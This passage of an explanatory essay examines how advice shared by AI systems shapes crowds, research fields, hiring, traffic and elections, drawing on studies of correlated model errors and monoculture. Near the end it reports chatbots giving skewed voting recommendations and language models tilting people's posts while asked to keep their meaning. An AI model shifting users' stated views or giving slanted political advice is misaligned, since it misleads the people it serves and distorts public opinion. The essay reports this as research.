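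At half weight, the advice improves the crowd's average if the adviser's typical error is less than about 1.7 times that of the average. An adviser that is off by 4 points therefore makes a fully independent crowd less accurate, because that crowd's average is off by only 0.1. The same adviser helps once people's errors have a correlation of a little over 0.05. It also helps a small group. The average of five fully independent people has a typical error of 4.5 points, so a committee of five would gain as much from the adviser as the correlated crowd did. If the adviser fully shares the crowd's bias, it must be more accurate than the crowd's average to help at all.

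*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites research in which the correlations between human forecasters' errors usually lie between 0.1 and 0.3. If that range holds for the questions people ask assistants, the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the first, and a good adviser will often make the crowd more accurate. The fully independent crowd is a useful warning, but it probably describes most populations poorly.

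### How much influence can one source keep?

In real life people also talk to each other after they have taken advice, and their estimates change again. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when a large society that learns this way will reach the truth. In their model, everyone starts with an independent estimate that is right on average but contains some error. Everyone then repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. If T is the table of these weights and p the list of estimates, one round of conversation is:

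p(t) = T p(t − 1)

Under fairly mild conditions, everyone eventually reaches the same estimate, which is a weighted average of the starting estimates. Each person's weight is their influence. People have a lot of influence if others listen to them, especially others who are influential themselves.

Golub and Jackson proved that the shared estimate approaches the truth as the society grows if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks toward zero. Otherwise that member's error keeps a fixed share of the final estimate, however many people join. A small group is enough to prevent the society from reaching the truth if everyone gives it some minimum of attention, even indirectly.

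The simplest version of the model, in which attention is mutual and everyone listens equally to all their contacts, shows roughly how large the effect is. In this version, a member's influence is their number of contacts divided by the total for the whole society. Suppose that each person has ten friends and that everyone is also in contact with the same adviser. The adviser's influence is then one twelfth, whether the society has a thousand members or a billion. If the adviser's typical error is 4 points, it leaves a small but permanent error of about a third of a point in the final estimate.

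Mutual attention is a generous assumption for an AI adviser, because users can do little to change its estimate. If everyone kept consulting an adviser whose estimate never changed, they would all end up with that estimate, but people do not usually keep averaging estimates on the same question forever. Many people who ask for advice also have no initial estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the averaging model to such cases and finds that the final opinion may reflect only a fraction of the information that members started with.

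The theorem is also of limited use in deciding whether a society should use an adviser, because it compares societies with an ideal in which starting errors are independent and centred on the truth. If everyone starts with the same bias, a society with no dominant member will settle on the biased answer, and an influential adviser without that bias could bring the society closer to the truth.

### Do AI advisers make the same mistakes?

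If different assistants made different mistakes, competition between companies would preserve some of the independence that a crowd needs. Spiro tested this with 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines people's probability forecasts for clearly defined events. The answers became known between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question, and the error was the gap between this probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

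The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77 (range 0.74 to 0.82). By the formula for the effective number of judges, three models with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3), so a panel of several AI advisers may add little variety. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

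Some of the questions were old enough that their answers may have been in the models' training data. When Spiro removed the questions that all three models answered confidently and correctly, about 27% of the total, the correlation hardly changed.

The correlation of 0.77 still overstates how alike the models are, because of how the study defines an error. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would miss each outcome by the same amount and in the same direction. Part of the correlation therefore reflects surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen. Spiro compares it with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but did not calculate the correlation for individual Metaculus forecasters on these questions, so the two figures may not be comparable.

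Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where models can be wrong in different ways. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

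Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, the assistants most useful to individuals may also provide the least variety. Shared mistakes also make one AI system a poor check on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given them too.

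They also simulated a job market, partly to test earlier predictions, such as those of the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, about what happens when many firms screen applicants with one algorithm. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, almost every applicant would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. A fair process would also turn some of these applicants away everywhere, because 20 careful recruiters would agree that certain people do not fit the job.

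### Is the agreement a sign of monoculture?

A *monoculture* is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems that behave alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that whether agreement on wrong answers is strong evidence of a monoculture depends on how one expects independent models to behave. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the paper it re-examines.) Assuming that independent models would choose randomly among the wrong answers is a weak standard, because a badly worded question with one tempting wrong answer will draw many models to it, just as it would draw many students who had never met.

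To allow for this, they borrowed a method from educational testing. The chance that model j gets item i right is:

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Each item was one possible answer to one question, so that the method could account for tempting wrong answers. The researchers estimated these values from the data and checked whether models still agreed more than the formula predicted. On the leaderboard with the 60% figure, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

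This could mean that the models are not very alike, but the researchers found another possible explanation when they repeated the analysis with OpenAI's models alone. These models probably share much of their design and training, yet they showed hardly any excess agreement until the researchers added models from other companies. If every model in a sample fails the same question, the method treats the question as hard, and it takes a different kind of model to show that others can answer it. Monoculture is therefore harder to measure when the models in a sample are more alike.

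Jo and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations for that leaderboard. The other leaderboard includes many open models from a wider range of contributors. Its models formed clusters that mostly matched who had built them and did not match differences in skill. The researchers conclude that these data contain some monoculture.

When a crowd follows the models, an error that everyone copies will not cancel out, whether it comes from similar training or from a question that misleads nearly everyone. The source of the error does matter in judging whether the assistants made things worse. If a question would have misled people just as badly without any assistant, their errors were already correlated, and the fair baseline is the lower part of the table above.

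### Have the models' mistakes reached human forecasts?

Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the study compared the last community forecast before that month with the first one after the start of February 2023. The forecasts had moved toward the answers the models would have given. They had also moved toward the actual outcomes, as forecasts should when news comes in, and the models' answers tended to lie in the same direction.

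Spiro found no clear effect of the models after allowing for the movement toward the truth. For every 10 points between a model's forecast and the community's earlier one, the community moved about 0.2 points toward the model, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The 95% confidence interval runs from a slight movement away from the models to 0.7 points toward them.

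There are other reasons not to read much into the result. It covers roughly the first two months of public access to ChatGPT, before the three models that supplied the forecasts existed. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. On a scale where lower is better and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, the community scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161. People with that record have little reason to copy an assistant, and if a few did, the site's median would hardly move. Following models of the generation tested would probably be a mistake for a community like this one. Newer models may forecast better, and people who ask about their jobs or health are not comparing their guesses with those of a well-calibrated crowd.

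The last part of the study bears on whether the adviser shares the crowd's bias. Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and compared the models' average error in each with the community's. Before ChatGPT, the two sets of errors were closely correlated (0.87). On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance that events would happen by about 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, they would be near the bottom row of the table, where shared advice helps the crowd only a little.

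After ChatGPT's launch the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were copying the models. But each correlation is based on only five data points, and some of the later points come from as few as six or eight questions. Neither correlation is strong evidence, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

### When nobody takes an average

Many decisions that people bring to an assistant are never pooled. A parent who asks how to put a baby to bed acts on the answer at home, and nobody averages it with what other parents do. If advice makes each parent more likely to do the right thing, more babies are safe, and the total is the sum of the individual results, so correlated errors may seem to do no extra harm.

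There is a separate cost, though, because people learn whether advice is good by comparing those who follow it with those who do not. When everyone follows it, there is nobody left to compare them with. The precision of such a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. If N people are split so that a share q follow the advice, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to:

1/(qN) + 1/((1 − q)N)

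Suppose a study of N people looks for harm by comparing those who follow the advice with those who don't, and individual outcomes have a variance of 1 in both groups. With an even split, the variance of the estimated difference is 4/N. If 99% follow the advice, it is about 101/N, so the study would need about 25 times as many people to detect the same harm equally well. If everyone follows the advice, this kind of study can't detect the harm because there is no comparison group.

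The advice to lay babies on their fronts shows how serious the consequences of shared advice can be. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. The first to recommend front sleeping appeared in 1943, and a substantial share of the texts recommended it from 1954 to 1988. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended laying babies on their backs in the 1955 edition of his bestselling guide, then on their fronts a year later. He later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit. He meant well and his explanation was plausible, but nobody had tested it.

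Front sleeping is now known to be a major cause of sudden infant death. By 1970 researchers had published two studies that compared the sleeping positions of babies who had died with those of healthy babies. Together, the studies showed that the odds of sudden death were about three times as high on the front as on the back, although the estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). The books kept recommending the front for almost two more decades. When campaigns in the early 1990s told parents to avoid it, sudden infant deaths fell by 50% to 70% in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the old advice led to about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the figure for England and Wales crude because they assumed that, without the old advice, the death rate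 would have been what it was just after the campaign.

The more widely parents followed the advice, the less harmful it looked. In studies from before the advice changed, the odds of sudden death were about 3 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. In later studies they were about 7 times as high. In one of the review's studies, from Hong Kong in the late 1980s, 6% of healthy babies slept on their fronts, compared with 44% of those who died, though there were only 16 deaths. In another, from southern California a few years later, 68% of healthy babies and 67% of those who died slept on their fronts, which would suggest no danger.

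Gilbert and colleagues think the main reason is the "healthy adopter" effect. Families whose babies were at low risk for other reasons, such as better living conditions, were more likely to follow the current advice. When the advice was to put babies to sleep on their fronts, those who slept on their backs came disproportionately from higher-risk families, which hid much of the benefit of the safer position. So popular advice can leave fewer people available for comparison and make those who remain less suitable for it. The researchers mention other possible explanations, including parents misreporting how their baby had slept. In the Californian study, closely matching the two groups by hospital and ethnic background may also have hidden part of the difference.

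The mistake also lasted for reasons other than uniform advice. The advice was never fully uniform, and many of the books also accepted sleeping on the side or back. Evidence existed from 1970, but nobody combined the two studies, and no new study of sleeping position appeared until 1986, even though several researchers had already collected data. Gilbert and colleagues put most of the blame on the lack of systematic reviews. A randomised trial could have created a comparison group whatever most parents were doing, but the review found none.

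Widely shared advice also ended the problem. Once the campaigns began, millions of parents changed what they did within a few years, and the rapid fall in deaths gave the strongest evidence yet that front sleeping was dangerous. Wanting more variety now for the sake of research would make no sense. About one in five American mothers still don't put their babies to sleep on their backs, according to Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*, and it would be better if they did.

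The case matters for AI advice mainly where nobody yet knows the right answer. In the 1980s, parents in Hong Kong and California followed different customs, and researchers could learn from the difference. When Claude received the same family dilemma from 12 countries, its advice did not measurably change. If parents everywhere had followed one such adviser in 1980, and it had recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, researchers might have had no difference between Hong Kong and California to study.

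## When does good advice fail because everyone follows it?

The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts did harm because it was wrong. Other advice is right for each person who gets it, but loses its value when everyone gets it, like a tip about a quiet beach. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in science, hiring and traffic.

### Why should some researchers pursue the worse idea?

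Suppose that 100 researchers are looking for a treatment for a disease and can choose between two approaches. Approach A would work with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.4, independently of each other. Each approach needs 50 researchers, and any beyond that add nothing. An adviser who tells every researcher that A is the better bet is correct. If all 100 follow the advice, the chance of finding a treatment is 0.6. If they split evenly, they fail only if both approaches fail, so the chance of success is:

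1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.4) = 0.76

The 50 people who took the worse bet raised everyone's chances by 16 percentage points.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Kitcher describes a conflict between what is rational for a scientist and what is best for science. He imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between two theories when a new experiment shifts the evidence from 51–49 in favour of one to 51–49 in favour of the other. If every chemist switches sides at once, each acts rationally, but Kitcher calls the community badly run. If they all relied on one AI adviser, a single update could make them switch together.

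Kitcher also gives a more gradual version of the two-approach problem. If n researchers work on a method, their chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most the method can offer and k is how quickly extra effort pays off. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on method A is:

n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k

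If p_A = 0.5, p_B = 0.3 and k = 0.05, the best split of 100 researchers is about 55 on A and 45 on B. This gives a 74% chance of success, compared with 50% if everyone works on A. With 10 researchers, the formula puts slightly more than 10 on A, so they should all work on A. "Work on A" is therefore good advice for a group of 10 but poor advice for a group of 100, although A is equally promising in both cases.

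One of Kitcher's historical examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and they turned out to be right that the continents move. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because du Toit persisted, even if the evidence at the time made his choice unreasonable.

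A scientist can believe in A and still work on B, but Kitcher argues that she has no reason to if she only wants to find the truth for herself. She has a reason only once she considers what her colleagues are doing. An AI adviser would also need to know what they are doing, and a researcher who asks about her own project may not mention it. Less noble motives can help, because a researcher who wants credit for a discovery may prefer the approach with fewer people working on it.

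### Can researchers share too much?

A community can also settle on the wrong answer too early because its members all see the same results. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated researchers who choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each uses the method she thinks is better and updates her opinion using her own results and those she hears from others. If everyone sees the same unlucky early results, they may all go back to the old method, and then nobody collects the data on the new one that could correct the mistake. If each researcher hears from only a few others, some will miss the bad results and keep testing the new method.

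When the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, ten researchers who share all their results settle on the better method in about 89% of simulations. This rises to 97% if each sees only the results of two neighbours, but communities that share less take longer to agree.

But these figures depend on the two methods being almost equally good. If the new method is clearly better, a run of bad luck is much less likely to hide it. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) varies the model's settings and finds that sharing less helps only under some of them. Zollman himself, in a later survey (2025), concludes that there is no general answer to whether more connections help or hinder people in reaching reliable beliefs. An AI adviser that gave every researcher the same summary of all the results so far would come close to full sharing.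 On this evidence, that would be a concern mainly where the options are hard to tell apart.

### Has AI narrowed what scientists study?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024; *Nature*, 2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for a narrowing of scientific focus in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Most of these used AI to find patterns in data, for example with neural networks that classify images, rather than to advise people on what to study.

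The researchers compared how broad a range the papers covered using embeddings, like those that Jiang and colleagues used to compare chatbots' answers. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, and measured how far the most distant paper in each group was from the group's centre. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers, which were also more concentrated on particular topics. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

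According to the study's abstract, AI "shrinks" the range of topics, but the 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so they could cluster on fewer topics without noticeably narrowing the range across science as a whole.

The study also cannot fully establish that AI caused the clustering, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Scientists use AI most in topics with plenty of data, and those who adopt it may already have been working on such topics. The AI papers still covered less ground when the researchers compared topics with similar amounts of data, but those topics may have differed in other ways.

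Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't. But scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers were publishing only about 10% more by their tenth year than scientists with similar early records who never used it. Much of the threefold gap therefore probably reflects who chooses to use AI, and the same may be true of the gap in topics.

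Other studies give mixed evidence on whether AI narrows research. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that in most fields, the five most popular topics make up a larger share of AI papers than of other papers, by 20 percentage points. But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel. Both can be true, just as stories written with AI ideas can be individually more creative but more alike as a group. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes research by Hill and Stein on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on those with known structures. A shared tool can therefore spread researchers across more problems if it makes neglected ones easier to study.

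It is also unclear whether narrowing would be bad for science. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), a short blog post on the *Nature* study, says it need not be, and Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help with replication and practical solutions. They also found that a subfield's breadth had almost no correlation with how often its papers were cited or how much they disrupted earlier work. They take this as a sign that variety does no harm, but it is not evidence that variety helps.

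### How can a better ranking leave both employers worse off?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can both end up worse off by adopting a tool that is better for either of them alone. In their model, each firm hires one person from the same group of applicants, which it ranks using either its own recruiter or an algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest applicant on its ranking who is still available. The two recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

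A small example shows how the loss comes about. Suppose there are three applicants, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Averaged over going first and going second, a firm's hire is worth:

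| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so an adviser would be right to recommend it to either one. But if both adopt it, each averages 123.9, compared with 124.1 if both use their own recruiters. The firm that chooses first gains 4.9 from the more accurate ranking, but the firm that chooses second loses 5.4, because it gets the second name on the shared list instead of its own recruiter's fresh opinion on the remaining applicants.

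The general proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as a recruiter. Suppose one firm uses the algorithm and chooses first. The other firm does better with its own recruiter than with the algorithm's second choice, because it gets the recruiter's first choice unless the first firm has already hired that person. This requires that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first applicant on either list is still better on average than the second on that list.

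As the algorithm improves, it reaches a level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. So when both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as a firm with a recruiter would against a rival with the algorithm. But the firm with the recruiter would do better if its rival also used a recruiter, provided that a less accurate rival leaves better applicants behind. Both firms would therefore be better off if both used recruiters.

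If the algorithm then improves by a tiny amount more, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does. But both are still worse off than they would be with two recruiters, because the improvement is so small. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer because each driver takes her own fastest route.

The loss in the example is only about 0.2%, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best applicant first more than about 60.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe another case with three applicants and a loss of about 4%. They also show that the proof's conditions fail for some kinds of ranking error, and that in one standard model it makes no difference whether the firms share a ranking. So a better tool can make everyone worse off under ordinary assumptions, but the proof doesn't show that this is common.

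### Do applicants lose as well?

A shared ranking may be better for many of the people it ranks. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Each applicant has a true value that is the same for every firm, but the firms see only a score that contains some error. A firm makes offers to everyone whose score is above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

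If the firms score applicants independently, one high score is enough to get a job. With many firms, weak and strong applicants alike will get a lucky score somewhere, but the strong applicants' lucky scores will be higher. The cutoff rises until firms hire almost only the strongest applicants. Peng and Garg proved this for an unlimited number of firms, if very large scoring errors are rare enough. The firms do almost as well without sharing information as they would if they knew everyone's true value.

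If all the firms use the same score, one unlucky score can keep a strong applicant out of every job, and a weaker applicant is hired instead, so the firms hire weaker applicants on average. But an applicant who gets one offer gets offers from every firm, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice. Because the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are hired, and applicants as a group end up with jobs they like better.

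In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, shared mistakes left more people without an interview, but all the firms could interview the same applicants. Whether sharing a score leaves more people out therefore depends on whether the number of places is fixed.

A shared score also removes the advantage of applying to many firms, which helps people who can't afford many application fees. But the model leaves out differences in what firms are looking for, and Peng and Garg expect a shared score to do worse where those differences matter. In theory, firms could have both accuracy and independence. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that one dataset can sometimes produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. This approach does not work for someone unlike anyone in the data.

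### What if the advice changes what it predicts?

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a problem based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people want to go on the same evening, but they enjoy it only if fewer than 60 turn up, and each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. If a forecaster they all trust announces that 40 people will come, all 100 go and the bar is packed. If the forecast is 90, nobody goes. No such forecast can be correct if everyone believes it and acts on it in the same way.

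In Arthur's simulations, people used various rules to predict attendance from past weeks and switched to whichever of their rules had worked best. Attendance fluctuated around 60 because people who made different predictions made different choices. An adviser that gave them all the same prediction would remove this variety.

The adviser could still give everyone the same advice if it told them each to toss a coin. Attendance would then average 50 and reach 60 on only about 3% of evenings, though a few places would be left empty. Only people's actions need to vary, and identical advice can achieve that if it leaves part of the decision to chance.

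Navigation apps face a similar problem. Suppose that after an accident a main road takes 30 minutes, however many cars use it. A back road takes 10 minutes when it is empty and a minute longer for every 25 cars. If an app sent all 1,000 of its users down the back road because it was faster, their journey would take 50 minutes. A better app would keep updating its advice and stop recommending the back road once 500 cars were on it and both routes took 30 minutes. Each suggestion would then be correct, but nobody would arrive any earlier than if they had all stayed on the main road.

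The drivers as a group do best with 250 cars on the back road. Those drivers take 20 minutes, and the average for all drivers falls to 27.5. But the other 750 would still take 30 minutes on the main road, and any one of them could save time by switching. To keep them there, the app would have to direct them to the slower route or leave out the faster one, and its advice would no longer be in each driver's own interest.

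How much time apps save or waste on real roads is harder to establish. In 2018 Leonia, a small New Jersey town, closed about 60 streets to outside drivers at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through town to the George Washington Bridge. The closures suggest that drivers followed the apps and that residents suffered for it. They do not show that the average journey got longer, and the commuters may well have saved time. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar traffic with and without the apps.

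### How is this different from advice on a medicine dose?

The correct dose of paracetamol for a headache works equally well whether one person takes it or ten million do, so a single adviser can give everyone the same answer without making it less useful.

People compete for limited places in jobs, on roads and in bars, so each person who follows advice about them leaves less for the next. Advice about research can fail without this kind of competition. Approach A stays just as promising however many people choose it, but the community needs only one success, so once A has enough researchers, another would be more useful elsewhere. Forecasts fail when they are about the behaviour of the people who hear them. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because what people believe doesn't affect whether it rains.

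Some advice, such as which side of the road to drive on, becomes more valuable when everyone follows it. The effects of some medical advice also depend on how many people follow it. A course of antibiotics may be right for the patient, but bacteria become more resistant as more people use antibiotics.

The job question from the first section has parts of both kinds. Other users' decisions don't affect how many months a person's savings would last, but they do affect whether a new field will pay well if the assistant has recommended that field to a million other people.

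A rough test is whether a person would still follow the advice if she knew that everyone else had received it. A patient would still take the same dose, but a driver might ignore an app's suggested route and stay on the main road, even if she had no complaint about how the app chose it. The test misses some cases, because a researcher who only wants the better bet for herself would still choose A.

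## How can a small shift in each person grow into a large social effect?

In traffic and hiring, shared advice fails because people compete for the same places. A slight influence can also have a large effect where nobody competes. It may reach so many people that their small shifts add up, or a few votes may decide the outcome. People may also pass on a changed opinion to each other, and AI models may learn it from text that earlier models helped write.

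### Small changes in many people

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the basic argument about disease in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), where he pointed out that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk was many times higher for mothers aged 40 and over than for mothers under 30, but the younger mothers had so many more babies that they accounted for about half of all cases, compared with 13% for the older ones.

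The same arithmetic applies to influence. A swindler who completely controls 1,000 victims changes 1,000 decisions, far fewer than the 200,000 in the job example. Rose also described a "prevention paradox," in which a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part. Similarly, a harmful influence can cause a large total loss while giving hardly anyone much reason to complain.

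His argument only works if small changes have some effect. An opinion that moves from 50 to 51 on a 100-point scale may not alter anything its owner does. But opinions vary, and in a large population some people are always close to the point where they would act differently. Suppose that support for a proposal follows a bell curve, and that people vote for it if their support is above the curve's midpoint, so that the vote is tied. If everyone's support then rises by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the share of voters who cross the line is about:

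0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02

The 0.40 is the height of the curve at its midpoint. Few people would notice such a small change in themselves, but it turns the tie into a 52% to 48% win. Far from the midpoint, fewer people cross the line but the proportional change is larger. If only people more than two standard deviations above the original average do something drastic, such as joining a blockade, the same shift increases their number by about 12%.

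### How few votes decide an election

In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have won. That is about one Florida voter in 22,000, an effect too small for any ordinary persuasion experiment to detect.

An experiment on Facebook showed how a very small effect adds up among voters. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) ran it with the company during the 2010 American congressional elections and described it in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*. About 60 million users saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed the faces of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Roughly 600,000 saw the message without the faces, and a similar number saw no message. The researchers then looked up about six million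 of these users in public voting records.

Users who saw the message with their friends' faces were slightly more likely to have voted than users who saw no message, but the message without faces made no measurable difference. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message with faces directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, or one for every thousand people who saw it, and another 280,000 among those people's friends. The second figure is less certain because it sums tiny effects across a very large number of friendships.

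The experiment measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for, so it can't show that the message changed an election result. Extra votes for both sides partly cancel out. The message was also an open appeal to do something most people approve of, which is different from advice on which candidate to choose.

### Chatbots as voting aids

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested advice of that kind before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Mistral with two established online voting aids. It gave the chatbots 1,500 invented voter profiles and asked which three parties best fitted each one, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

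Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked one of two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. There were fifteen parties, so if the profiles were spread evenly among them, these two together should have come first about 13% of the time. Firstpost reports that centrist parties were equally represented in the profiles but hardly appeared in the answers. According to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*, the chatbots almost never suggested the centre-right CDA, even to voters whose views matched it exactly. The authority did not think the companies had done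 this on purpose.

Much of this advice was inaccurate, so it was not benign, but a right-leaning voter who got the answer "PVV" would have had little reason to find it odd.

The test involved no real voters, so it shows what the chatbots recommended but not whether anyone followed the advice. Still, a small shift could have changed who came first in the election. The liberal party D66 finished about 30,000 votes ahead of the PVV, out of more than ten million. According to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, D66 was one of the parties that barely appeared in the chatbots' answers. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) cites a survey in which one in ten Dutch citizens planned to ask a chatbot how to vote. If one in ten voters did so, that was about a million people, and the PVV would have come first if 1.5% of them had switched to it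 from D66. Nobody knows how many switched in either direction. D66 won anyway, so the chatbots' lean away from it did not decide who came first, though it may have narrowed the margin.

The authority repeated the test before the municipal elections of March 2026, this time including Claude. Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that when a chatbot named a first choice, it was a local party in only 1% of cases, although local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections. Recommendations to test users are not quite comparable with real votes, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The authority suspects that the training data contain little about local parties. Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* reports that the chatbots declined to give advice in just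 7% of requests.

AI advice may matter most in small contests, because voters know least about them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a woman in Los Angeles County who faced dozens of local contests on one ballot, photographed it and asked Claude. A voter like her has few opinions of her own to weigh against the answer. Local contests also often draw few voters, so fewer changed votes can decide one.

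### When AI edits what people say to each other

Bond and colleagues attributed most of the extra votes to friends, and opinions can spread between friends too. AI systems now rewrite or explain some of the posts people exchange. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) first measured whether the rewriting is neutral. They asked nine language models to draft social media posts from short arguments, or to improve posts that people had written, while preserving the writer's meaning. The posts covered 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The researchers used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and defined bias as the difference between the new score and the original one.

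When Google's model Gemma 3 improved people's posts, it made them more favourable to every topic except atheism, and the other models mostly showed similar patterns. Gemma's edits favoured both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the bias may be a general tendency to make text more positive. The opinion a model gave when asked directly correlated only moderately with its edits (0.41). The models expressed a positive view of atheism, for example, but made posts about it less favourable. No human readers scored the posts, so it is unclear how much of the bias people would notice.

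Tsirtsis and colleagues then built a model of how such edits could affect a whole network. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and keeps revising it:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions they see

The number λ is a person's stubbornness, the weight they always give to the opinion they started with. What they see of other people's opinions has passed through the AI, which turns an opinion x into:

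f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the opinion the AI pulls people toward, and 1 − m is how strongly it pulls. The effect is the same as if everyone had an extra neighbour who always held opinion ν.

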